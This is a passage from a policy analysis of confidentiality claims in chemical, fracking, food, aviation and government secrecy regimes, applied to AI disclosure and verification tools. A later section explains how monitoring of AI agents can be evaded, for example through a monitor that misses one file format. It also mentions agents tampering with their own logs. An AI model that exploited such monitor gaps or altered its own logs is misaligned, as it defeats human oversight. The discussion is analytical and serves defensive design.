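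The agency could not review everything on time. In October 2024 it had 7,121 cases under review, up from 5,862 three months earlier. The April 2025 table gives 17,364, but its other rows leave only about 7,500 cases unaccounted for, so the first digit is probably a misprint. A separate deadline, for checking old claims about the identities of chemicals in use, slipped from February 2024 to February 2026, and technical problems delayed some of the final decisions. Information stays secret while a claim waits for review, so a backlog favours companies with weak claims.

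When the agency approves a claim to hide a chemical's identity, it gives the chemical a unique identifier. Documents about the chemical carry that identifier, so researchers can connect them without learning the chemical's name.

### Fracking fluids

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, drilling companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to extract oil and gas from shale. People living nearby want to know which chemicals might reach their water. Since 2011 companies have reported the chemicals they use on FracFocus, a website run by the Ground Water Protection Council and supported by the industry. Reporting there was voluntary at first, but 23 states now require it.

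For each fracking job, a company fills in one form with every chemical's standard identification number. If it considers a chemical a trade secret, it can write "proprietary" instead of the number. FracFocus' *Trade Secrets* explains that state laws protect such formulas, and that this limited the database's completeness from the start.

In 2012, fracking companies kept at least one chemical secret on 65% of disclosure forms, according to a press count reported in SEJ's *Hydraulic Fracturing* (2012). Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2023), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, found that the share rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. Over the same period, the weight of the secret ingredients quadrupled from 728 million pounds a year to 2.96 billion, while the number of fracking jobs fell by more than half. Much of that growth came from bigger jobs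 and from companies starting to label as proprietary the sand or ceramic grains that hold the cracks open. These grains are far heavier than the other ingredients, so the weight exaggerates how much more secretive companies became about the rest.

Counting forms can also mislead, because a form that hides one ingredient out of thirty counts the same as one that hides them all. The share of ingredients that companies hid is much smaller. *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) analysed 96,449 forms from 2011 to 2015. It found a withholding rate of 16.5% for the later forms, compared with 11% in an earlier EPA analysis, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*. Both figures appear to refer to ingredients, not forms. The higher rate surprised Konschnik, who had expected companies to grow more comfortable with disclosure as more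 states adopted the registry.

The registry also tried to remove the main reason for secrecy. On a traditional form, the chemicals in a product such as Halliburton's corrosion inhibitor HAI-404M are listed beside the product's name, so a rival can read off most of the recipe. Under the newer "systems approach", the form lists the products and all the chemicals in the well separately, without linking them. Neighbours can still find out what went into the ground, but a rival can't tell which of the chemicals are in HAI-404M.

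*Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) used 108,137 forms to check whether the new format worked. Hardly anyone used the format while it was optional, but only 56% of the forms in it had a secret ingredient, compared with 91% of traditional forms. FracFocus made the new format the default in 2016.

| Forms with at least one secret ingredient | Systems approach | Traditional |
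|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 56% | 91% |
| July to September 2016 | 76% | 93% |
| October to December 2018 | 88% | 85% |

The advantage disappeared within about two years. The early results had probably come from companies that already wanted to disclose more, and the same format did little to increase disclosure by other companies. Trickey and colleagues also counted invalid entries as secret, which is one reason their percentages for earlier years are higher than those of Underhill and colleagues. By Trickey and colleagues' measure, withholding across all forms hardly changed, while Underhill and colleagues found a steady rise.

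If companies had mainly feared that rivals would reconstruct their products, a format that makes this difficult should have reduced the number of claims. That it didn't is some evidence that many claims were broader than the reason for them. A company could reply that the bare list still gives something away, since a rival who sees an unusual chemical on it learns that the chemical is worth trying. This is fair for a new ingredient. It's less convincing for the entries where, as Underhill and colleagues report, the company marked the identification number as proprietary and then named a common chemical such as ethylene glycol in the next field. (Those names are sometimes wrong, so not every case is an obvious contradiction.)

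Hardly anyone could challenge a company's trade-secret claim. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013) notes that public-records laws don't apply to the registry, and that a landowner could not challenge a claim unless the company had also reported to the state. According to Hattingh, several states have rules that can require a fracking company to justify its secrets, and the federal rules on hazardous chemicals go further by letting members of the public petition for a challenge. But Underhill and colleagues describe state oversight as limited or absent. Every state except California lets companies simply label a chemical's identity proprietary, and even in California a company can obtain trade-secret status.

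### Publishing by default in European food safety

In the European Union, companies that want to sell a new pesticide, food additive or genetically modified crop submit studies, which they usually pay for themselves, to the European Food Safety Authority. After a long public dispute over secret studies of the weedkiller glyphosate, the EU passed Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. The authority now publishes the studies supporting an application by default, withholding only specific items for which the company has obtained confidentiality.

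The general law lists four kinds of information that may stay secret:

- the production process
- commercial links between the applicant and its producers or importers
- sourcing, market shares and business strategy
- the exact proportions of the ingredients.

Laws on particular products add a few more items. The first and last items don't cover information that is relevant to assessing safety. The company must also give verifiable reasons why publication could significantly harm its interests. The authority then decides, and the company can ask it to reconsider before going to court. Even information that qualifies as confidential can be disclosed if officials need to protect public health urgently, or if it forms part of the authority's conclusions about foreseeable effects on health.

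Two other provisions address problems that redaction rules can't solve. Companies and laboratories must notify the authority when they commission a study to support an application, so a company can't easily leave out a study that went badly. Even after a study is published, the law still stops rivals from using it to get their own products approved, so the company gives up secrecy but keeps much of the commercial value that secrecy protected.

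This regulation shows that lawmakers can write a closed list of permitted secrets for industries that guard their formulas closely. The law is recent, and there is no before-and-after evidence to compare with the American studies.

### Protected reports in aviation

People sometimes share information only if it will be kept confidential. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

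The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details and puts many of the accounts in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

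The system has received well over a million reports. This is limited evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting, because pilots also get protection from penalties and air traffic grew. Denmark provides a clearer comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, promised not to punish them and kept their reports confidential. Danish air traffic controllers went from filing about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year. An increase of that size is unlikely to be chance, but three things changed together, and the promise not to punish people may explain most of it. More reports also aren't necessarily more candid ones, and it is hard to measure what people leave out.

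Protection seems likely to bring in more reports, though it is less certain that secrecy is the part that matters. The American system keeps the reporter's name secret and publishes the account of what went wrong. An AI developer can cite this precedent to argue for protecting an engineer who admits to misconfiguring a test, but it is a poor argument for withholding a description of the misconfiguration.

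Bommasani and colleagues favour a system for reporting harms from AI after release, and some of the same protections might help it work. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder, though. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but only a few companies could have filed a report of an unusual failure in a very capable model. Unlike a pilot, a company may also fear lawsuits and lost customers more than fines, and a regulator can waive only the fines.

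### Which of these rules would suit AI

These records support routine review of confidentiality claims more than any other measure. The share of contracts with redactions rose when companies no longer had to ask the SEC for permission. Chemical companies lost a large share of their claims when officials began checking them, and the new fracking form changed little when nobody was checking. The evidence that unchecked claims become more common is stronger than the evidence that they hide something terrible. SEC staff also missed some bad news even when they reviewed every application.

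AI regulators would have far fewer confidentiality claims to review than the EPA. Suppose a dozen developers each publish four risk reports a year, with five redactions in each, as in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. That makes 240 passages a year. The SEC received 1,239 confidentiality applications in fiscal 2018, some of them for long contracts. A small office could read all 240 passages, but it would be harder to hire people who can judge whether a passage about training methods would really be valuable to a competitor.

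An office that reviews confidentiality claims should publish how many it receives, narrows and refuses. The EPA's totals let outsiders see that early approvals had given an overly favorable impression and that the backlog was growing. The SEC's comments are private, so other companies can't use them to learn where the limit is.

A separate rule for safety information would be harder to copy in AI. In chemicals and food, laboratories test whether a product is poisonous by a standard published method, such as dosing rats, and the results usually reveal little about how the product is made. AI developers often invent their own tests, and a technique that stops a model from helping with a weapon may be closely related to one that makes it follow a customer's instructions. A test of whether a model can automate research also helps the developer build a model that can. If the European exception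 for anything relevant to safety applied to AI, it might cover much of a developer's most valuable knowledge.

The distinction is still worth keeping, since a developer can usually publish a test's result without its method. Where readers need the method too, shared tests would help, because a company can't claim a trade secret in a procedure that all its rivals use. But developers might train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, which is a problem rat studies don't have. An outside body could keep the questions private and publish only the procedure.

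The European protection against reusing a rival's studies has no good equivalent for AI methods. A food company that reads a competitor's study still needs its own to get approval, but an AI developer that reads how a competitor trains its models can copy the method. Patents protect some techniques, but they take time to get and require the developer to publish the technique. AI developers therefore have a stronger case than food companies for keeping real trade secrets confidential, and a regulator would have to rely more on confidential review and less on publication.

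Other features need only a change of scale:

- Ten years is far too long for most AI secrets. A year or two would suit a training method, with renewal if the developer can still justify it. The EPA's 90 days for a review is also long in a field where a company may have replaced the model by then.
- A code for each secret item, like the ones for confidential chemicals, would let readers see that the test withheld from this report is the same one withheld from the last.
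- Developers could notify a regulator when they begin a major safety test, as food companies do, and later explain any that they left out. This addresses a test that a developer drops from a summary, which no review of redactions would find.

Expensive applications probably discouraged weak confidentiality claims at the SEC, but they also priced out small companies with good ones. A high fee would hardly restrain the largest AI developers, whose disclosures matter most, because they could easily afford the SEC's old process. Requiring a short written reason for each redaction should deter most careless claims at much lower cost, if there is a serious chance that somebody will read it.

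These records are mainly about commercial secrets. A price list or a friction reducer doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so the officials who refused those claims risked little if they were wrong. A mistaken release of hazardous information can't be undone. A regulator should therefore be slower to overrule a hazard claim than the EPA was to overrule a chemical company, though it could still read the withheld passage.

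## What over-classification does to government secrecy

Governments kept hazardous secrets long before AI developers did, and several official inquiries in the United States have examined what happens when officials keep too many secrets. Over-classification means marking information as secret when the rules don't require it, or marking it as more secret than they require.

### Who may classify, and why they classify too much

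The main American rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure:

- Confidential, for damage to national security
- Secret, for serious damage
- Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage.

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and the officials they designate may classify something for the first time, a group of about 2,000 people in the mid-2010s. They must be able to describe the damage they expect from disclosure, and they must set a date or event for declassification. Anyone with a security clearance who repeats the information in a new document must carry the marking over, which is called derivative classification. In fiscal 2016, agencies reported about 39,000 original classification decisions and about 55 million derivative ones.

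As written, the order favours openness more than the state AI laws do. Officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about whether to do so. The order forbids classification to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, lets people with clearances challenge a marking, and allows penalties for over-classifying as well as for leaking.

A government employee who releases a real secret may lose their job or go to prison, but one who marks a harmless document Secret will probably face no penalty. The 9/11 Commission wrote that "No one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information". AI developers' staff have a similar incentive to withhold too much. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it said was mishandling of sensitive information. No developer is known to have disciplined anyone for redacting too much.

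The mosaic theory, as intelligence agencies call it, is a respectable argument for erring towards secrecy. A foreign analyst can combine several harmless facts into a harmful one, and the official marking a single document can't see the other facts. But the theory applies to almost any fact, so it can't help an official decide which facts to release.

### Estimates of how much is over-classified

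The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported unanimously in 1997 that the government classified too much. It treated secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public can't read. It also argued that officials could protect important secrets better if they kept fewer secrets.

Some insiders have estimated how much classified material is over-classified. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that it was perhaps half. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought three quarters of the classified material he had read for it shouldn't have been classified. Both figures are impressions from reading a great deal of secret material, and neither is based on a sample.

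Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. It required better training and required inspectors general to check how well their agencies followed the rules. The inspectors' findings were milder than the insiders' estimates. The Justice Department's inspector general examined a small sample of 141 documents and found no sign of widespread misclassification, though many staff misunderstood the rules. An inspector who checks whether a document follows the agency's classification guide will miss over-classification if the guide itself is too broad.

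People also often cite the record of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, where officials from several agencies hear appeals when an agency refuses a request to declassify a document. In its first two decades, the panel released all or part of about seven in ten of the documents it ruled on. Appealed documents are not a random sample, so this rate doesn't measure how often agencies wrongly withhold documents. Suppose an agency receives requests for 1,000 documents and withholds 100. If requesters appeal 20 of those refusals and the panel releases all or part of 14 documents, it has overruled the agency in 70% of appeals, but in only 14% of refusals and 1.4% of requests.

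The rate can mislead in both directions:

- Requesters appeal when they think they can win, which raises the rate.
- Many of the documents are decades old. Releasing one now doesn't show that the original classification was wrong.
- A partial release counts even if the panel restored a single sentence.
- On the other hand, the agency had already reviewed these documents and insisted on secrecy, so they should include some of its best cases.
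- Nobody can request a document they don't know about, and those never reach the panel.

The record shows that agencies often defend secrets that officials from other agencies, looking at the same page, consider unnecessary. This is a good reason to have someone other than the author review a redaction. It provides little evidence about what share of all secrets are unnecessary.

### From too many secrets to weaker ones

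Critics of over-classification usually make a causal argument in four steps. Justice Potter Stewart gave the first in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, writing that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified".

| Claimed effect | Evidence | What is still assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop respecting the markings | Officials' testimony, and classified papers found in the homes of former leaders | That excessive marking caused the carelessness |
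| Leaks increase | Leakers often say that the material should have been public | The increase itself, since nobody can count leaks reliably |
| Agencies fail to share | Detailed reconstructions by the 9/11 Commission | How much was due to over-classification and how much to other barriers |
| Real secrets become harder to protect | About four million people with clearances, and security costs above $18 billion in fiscal 2017 | That fewer secrets would have prevented particular losses |

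The best evidence is for the failure to share information. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't put them on a watchlist until August 2001. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar, an analyst misread the rules on sharing intelligence and kept criminal investigators out of the search. The 9/11 Commission blamed excessive secrecy between agencies in general, but in this case confusion over legal rules mattered at least as much as classification markings.

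The fourth step is plausible because unnecessary secrets require safes, secure networks and more people with clearances, any of whom could betray a real secret. But the experiments on secret information suggest some caution about the first step, since readers gave slightly more weight to documents labeled secret. Some readers can still respect a marking after others have stopped taking it seriously.

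The chain is mostly conjecture when applied to AI developers. The step about sharing information applies best, because a company that treats every weakness in its safeguards as secret can't warn a rival with the same weakness. Leaks are a reasonable worry, but there is no good record of employees leaking material because they thought a redaction was excessive.

### The White House testing framework

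The federal government has since created its own confidentiality dispute over AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release, and selected "trusted partners" also get early access. Classified benchmarks determine which models the framework covers. The National Security Agency administers these benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

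Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and declined to publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A day later, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same companies had yet to see details. Both could be true if the final text differed from the draft, but outsiders cannot easily settle even this small question.

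On 4 August, the administration told a handful of companies that the text would stay private and that it planned a public event to promote it. The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for the reasons, but it argued elsewhere that parts of the evaluation needed secrecy and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the White House wouldn't necessarily share material merely because it was unclassified. Protecting classified information is a proper reason to withhold the benchmarks, but the spokesperson's remark gives no reason to withhold unclassified material.

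On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers. Companies can't easily decide whether to volunteer if they haven't seen the terms.

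It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), ten days after the June order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. After this, a developer may not feel free to decline a review, and the public can't tell what the government can do to a company that declines.

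### The suit over the records

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists the framework's complete text first. It also covers the framework's legal basis, its participants, and GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI tools help to find. Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

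The group argues in its brief that the June order provided for classifying only the method for deciding which models are covered, and so gives no reason to think that the access period or the choice of trusted partners would be secret. This is one party's reading, but it fits what the White House said in August.

The first release came within two weeks and had 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing legible in it beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The parties then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused that too on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* contrasts this refusal with the September agreement. The agreement may have covered only which records to search for and when to answer, so the refusal may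 not have broken it.

The government listed 30 records with 60 pages and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

| Record | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation and legal advice |
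| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential commercial information |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. So either officials classified the framework after August, they described it wrongly then, or an unclassified framework contains some classified passages. The classification order lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but only case by case and under the direction of senior officials. If only some passages are classified, the government should normally release the rest, but it said that no part of any record could reasonably be separated and released. That is hard to believe of a seven-page document unless it consists mainly of thresholds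 and test methods. In its letter, the government also predicts "grave damage" from disclosure, a phrase that matches neither the Secret nor the Top Secret standard.

The government has a better excuse for secrecy in the messages about trusted partners. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This may justify hiding the names, but it also means that public officials now use a developer's commercial confidentiality as a reason not to say who gets a powerful model first. The criteria for choosing partners could be public without exposing any customer.

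Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November. Since then, the politics have changed more than the case appears to have. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. From January, those committees will have subpoena power, which the members who wrote to Anthropic about its incident logs lacked. The committees could subpoena the framework, though a White House can resist for a long time.

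### What "reviewed by the government" is worth

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". But neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Readers learn from his statement that officials had access to the model, but not what they tested or found.

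To see how much the missing details matter, suppose one new model in five has a serious flaw, and a reader learns that a particular model passed a government review.

| What the reader knows about the review | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is strict | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| It is lax | 95% | 100% | 19% |
| It is equally likely to be strict or lax | – | – | 13% |
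| Every submitted model counts as "reviewed" | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Passing a strict review cuts the reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to 5%. If the reader can't tell whether the review was strict, a pass lowers the estimate by less than half as much. In the last row, a pass doesn't lower it at all, and "reviewed by the government" seems closest to that row, because a developer can say it whatever the result. Still, the government showed in June that it will stop a model it objects to, so an uninterrupted release may mean that officials saw nothing they considered alarming, though the public doesn't know what would alarm them.

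Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that a government evaluation should provide a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, which it can't do if it is secret. Secrecy also invites speculation that a company passed because of its political connections or failed for lack of them. The article accepts secrecy for details that could help a cyberattack, but not for the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

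A Semafor columnist defends part of the arrangement. He argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the reviews actually serve to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, including in offensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, the secrecy is easier to justify, but the review isn't a safety check and developers shouldn't present it as one.

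Other federal testing has become less visible too. In May the Commerce Department removed details of its agreements to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft, and Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The department's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some people think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings, which would be hard to detect while they go unpublished.

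The secrecy may also extend to developers' own documents. If the benchmarks are classified, a model's score on them may be too, and the developer can't lawfully publish it in a system card. The state laws allow redactions for national security, so the developer's redaction would be valid even if the government's classification was overbroad.

### Whether publishing safeguards helps attackers

Many of these decisions rest on the belief that a safeguard works better if attackers don't know how it works. An attacker who knows what a filter looks for can word requests to avoid it, and one who knows which systems hold a model's weights can skip weeks of searching. Defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one, so anything that slows the search helps. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), which favours transparency, concedes that this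 belief is technically correct. A well-built system may be harder to attack if its design is also secret.

Cryptographers object to relying on the secrecy of a design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the principle as "The enemy knows the system". Designers therefore put everything that must stay secret into the key. A key is short, few people need it, and its owner can replace it in minutes after a theft, whereas every engineer who worked on a design knows it, and replacing it may take years.

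Hall and colleagues add that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, since an attacker may find it independently. Publication lets outsiders find flaws before attackers do and lets other designers avoid them. They caution, following the security expert Bruce Schneier, that publication helps only if competent people study the system and its owner fixes what they find.

Security engineers usually practice coordinated disclosure rather than publishing everything at once. Whoever finds a flaw tells the owner privately, the owner gets time to fix it, and the details then become public. The secrecy has a purpose and an end, which many confidentiality claims in AI lack.

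By this standard, the benchmark questions in the White House framework resemble a key, because a developer could train a model on them and the government can write new ones. The 30-day access period, the definition of a covered model and the rules for choosing partners are part of the design, and a good review would still work if people read them. Thresholds are a harder case, because a developer that knew the exact line might aim just below it.

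### Where AI safeguards fit the reply

Many of a developer's protections are ordinary computer security, so Kerckhoffs' principle applies directly. Encryption, limits on which staff can copy the weights, and the isolation of test environments should all remain secure even when described publicly. The model weights are a little like a key because they must stay secret, but a developer can't change them after a theft. Protecting them is therefore more important, which gives the developer a reason to have outsiders examine the protections.

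Some monitoring can also remain effective after the developer discloses it. Suppose a developer announces that it checks a random 5% of an AI agent's actions. An agent that takes 100 harmful steps would escape detection only about 0.6% of the time, assuming that checking a harmful step always reveals the harm. Knowing the percentage doesn't help the agent much, because it can't predict which actions the developer will pick, just as an attacker can't predict a randomly chosen cryptographic key.

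Suppose the monitor reads every action but misses harmful code in one file format. Anyone who learns this, including a model that finds the description in its training data, can evade the monitor every time by using that format. Anthropic reportedly kept weaknesses in its monitoring confidential for this kind of reason, which is sound while such a gap is open. Once the company closes the gap, publishing it might help other developers find the same one in their own systems.

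Refusal training and the filters that screen requests fit the principle least well. Both are learned from examples, and nobody can prove that they will withstand an attacker who knows how they work. Testers keep finding ways around them. A fix may require further training that weakens the model elsewhere, and if the developer has released the weights, it can't repair downloaded copies. A deadline that gives a software company time to release a patch may therefore be too short for an AI developer. The developer can reasonably withhold a working attack for longer while publishing how many hours testers needed to find it and how often it succeeded.

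The principle doesn't cover hazardous knowledge, such as a method for making a pathogen, because no improvement to the developer's systems would make it safe to publish.

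## Tests of tools that verify a claim without publishing its contents

A developer that can't safely publish a passage may still be able to prove something about it. In METR's reviews, people read the hidden text and attest to what they found. Readers then have to trust METR and the terms the developer set for it. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of that trust, but only for narrow kinds of statement, and random checks can help an auditor cover more in limited time.

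### Committing to a text before revealing it

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash or to recover a text from its hash.

A developer can publish the hash of its full risk report on the day it publishes the redacted version. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If the developer releases the full text three years later, anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published hash.

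A single hash of the whole report only helps if the developer eventually reveals all of it. To reveal one passage at a time, the developer can arrange the hashes in a tree. Take the invented page about a biological test, with its result, scoring method and prompts, and add a fourth passage that names the staff who ran the test:

1. The developer attaches a different random string, called a salt, to each passage and hashes each one. This gives four hashes, h1 to h4.
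2. It joins h1 and h2 and hashes the pair to get h12, then does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. It joins h12 and h34, hashes them to get a single value called the root, and publishes only the root.

Suppose a regulator later orders the developer to publish the result. The developer releases that passage, its salt, h2 and h34. A reader hashes the passage with its salt to get h1, combines h1 with h2 to get h12, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If this root matches the one published earlier, the result is the original one. The reader learns nothing about the scoring method, the prompts or the staff from the two hashes. Revealing one passage out of 1,024 takes only ten extra hashes.

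The salt keeps readers from working out a hidden passage by hashing guesses. Suppose the first passage read "novices completed 40% of the tasks with the model and 25% without it", and the developer hashed it without a salt. Someone who guessed the wording would have only 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs of whole percentages to try, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second. A long random salt adds far too many combinations to try. Each passage needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt with the first passage would let readers test guesses about the other three.

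A commitment proves that nobody has altered the text since the developer published the root, but not that the text is true. A developer that commits to a false score can later reveal the same score and pass the check. A commitment also can't force the developer to reveal anything. A developer could publish roots for two versions of a report and later reveal whichever looks better, so somebody has to keep a public record with exactly one root per report.

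Cryptographic commitments would still fill some gaps in the current rules. California requires developers to keep unredacted text for five years, but an attorney general who obtains it has no easy way to know that it is the original. A Merkle root published with the redacted report would let the attorney general check. An outside evaluator could also state the root of the version it read, so that a regulator who later sees the text could check that it is the same version.

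The developer would need to commit to each log entry as it is written. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents tampered with their own logs. Commitments made as the entries were written would have exposed any later edits, but not an entry that an agent had faked from the start.

Cryptographic commitments take little time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) used a hash tree to commit to the intermediate values in a run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in 5.8 milliseconds. Preparing to reveal a single value took 0.007 milliseconds. A developer can commit to a model's weights in the same way. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) did this for models with 30 to 33 billion parameters, and anyone with a copy of the same open model can recompute the tree's root.

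### Secure hardware and attestation

An outside evaluator testing a private model usually sends its prompts to the developer's servers. The developer could then read the prompts and train the next model to do well on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but few developers would hand over the weights.

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The evaluator and the developer both send encrypted secrets into it, a program inside runs the test, and only the agreed output comes out.

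Neither side should send anything until it knows that the enclave is genuine and runs the right program. The hardware provides this assurance by attestation, which works roughly as follows on the chips that NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes:

1. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into each chip and never exposes it to software.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs a record of the measurements.
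3. A verification service compares this record with a list of known good values.
4. If they match, the parties release the keys that decrypt their secrets inside the enclave.

NVIDIA reports that its latest chips run models at up to 98% of normal speed in this mode, but it sells the chips and so has reason to choose flattering tests.

Attestation proves that a particular program ran on a particular kind of hardware. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the service that checks the record, and whoever reviewed the program and judged it harmless. Attestation also doesn't show whether the weights inside the enclave are the ones customers use. To show that they are, the developer would have to commit to the weights and prove separately that its public service runs the same ones.

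### The double-blind test of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced what they called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator could not see the weights of Google's Gemini model, and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google had previously protected outsiders' prompts by contract and by promising not to log them, so evaluators had to trust Google to keep those commitments.

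One evaluator was AVERI, a think tank that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026 to promote audits of AI developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that the group was "not trying to be the auditors exactly" but planned some pilot audits. AVERI's evaluation used unreleased prompts from a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the tests, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

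Most of the difficulty came from the code, which each of the two users needed to run without letting the other read it. An enclave normally protects one user from the owner of the machine, but here it had to protect two users from each other. According to MINT Research, which summarises AVERI's report and the partners' joint technical report, the solution was to let each side redact parts of its code but restrict what those parts could do. The hidden sections may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network, and OpenMined's software checks this automatically. An evaluator can then approve code it can't read, because it knows the code can't send the evaluator's prompts anywhere.

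Redaction with these tools causes fewer problems than most redaction because the developer still proves the one fact about the hidden contents that the other side needs.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from standard components was too much work, so some of Google's code stayed in a form that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation record, and outsiders can't rebuild Google's enclave software from its source to confirm that it matches. A sceptic therefore still has to trust Google at two points, though cheating would require Google to deliberately subvert a security system it also sells to customers.

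The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest in its family, which had been generally available for over a year. It fitted on a single H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many, and the partners named encrypted clusters as their next goal. The test was still a large step up from a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. The enclave slows computation by less than 5%, according to NVIDIA figures cited in the technical report. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort.

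AVERI graded the responses and gave Google a confidential report. The partners verified the process, but nobody published a safety score. The enclave didn't require this secrecy, since the parties choose in advance who receives the output and could have included the public. A single small pilot may not have produced a score worth publishing, but a later test under the same arrangement could, and readers would have good reason to believe that Google hadn't seen the questions. If the developer remains the only recipient, the public gains little from the extra security.

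AVERI says it took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from several of those companies, including Google DeepMind.

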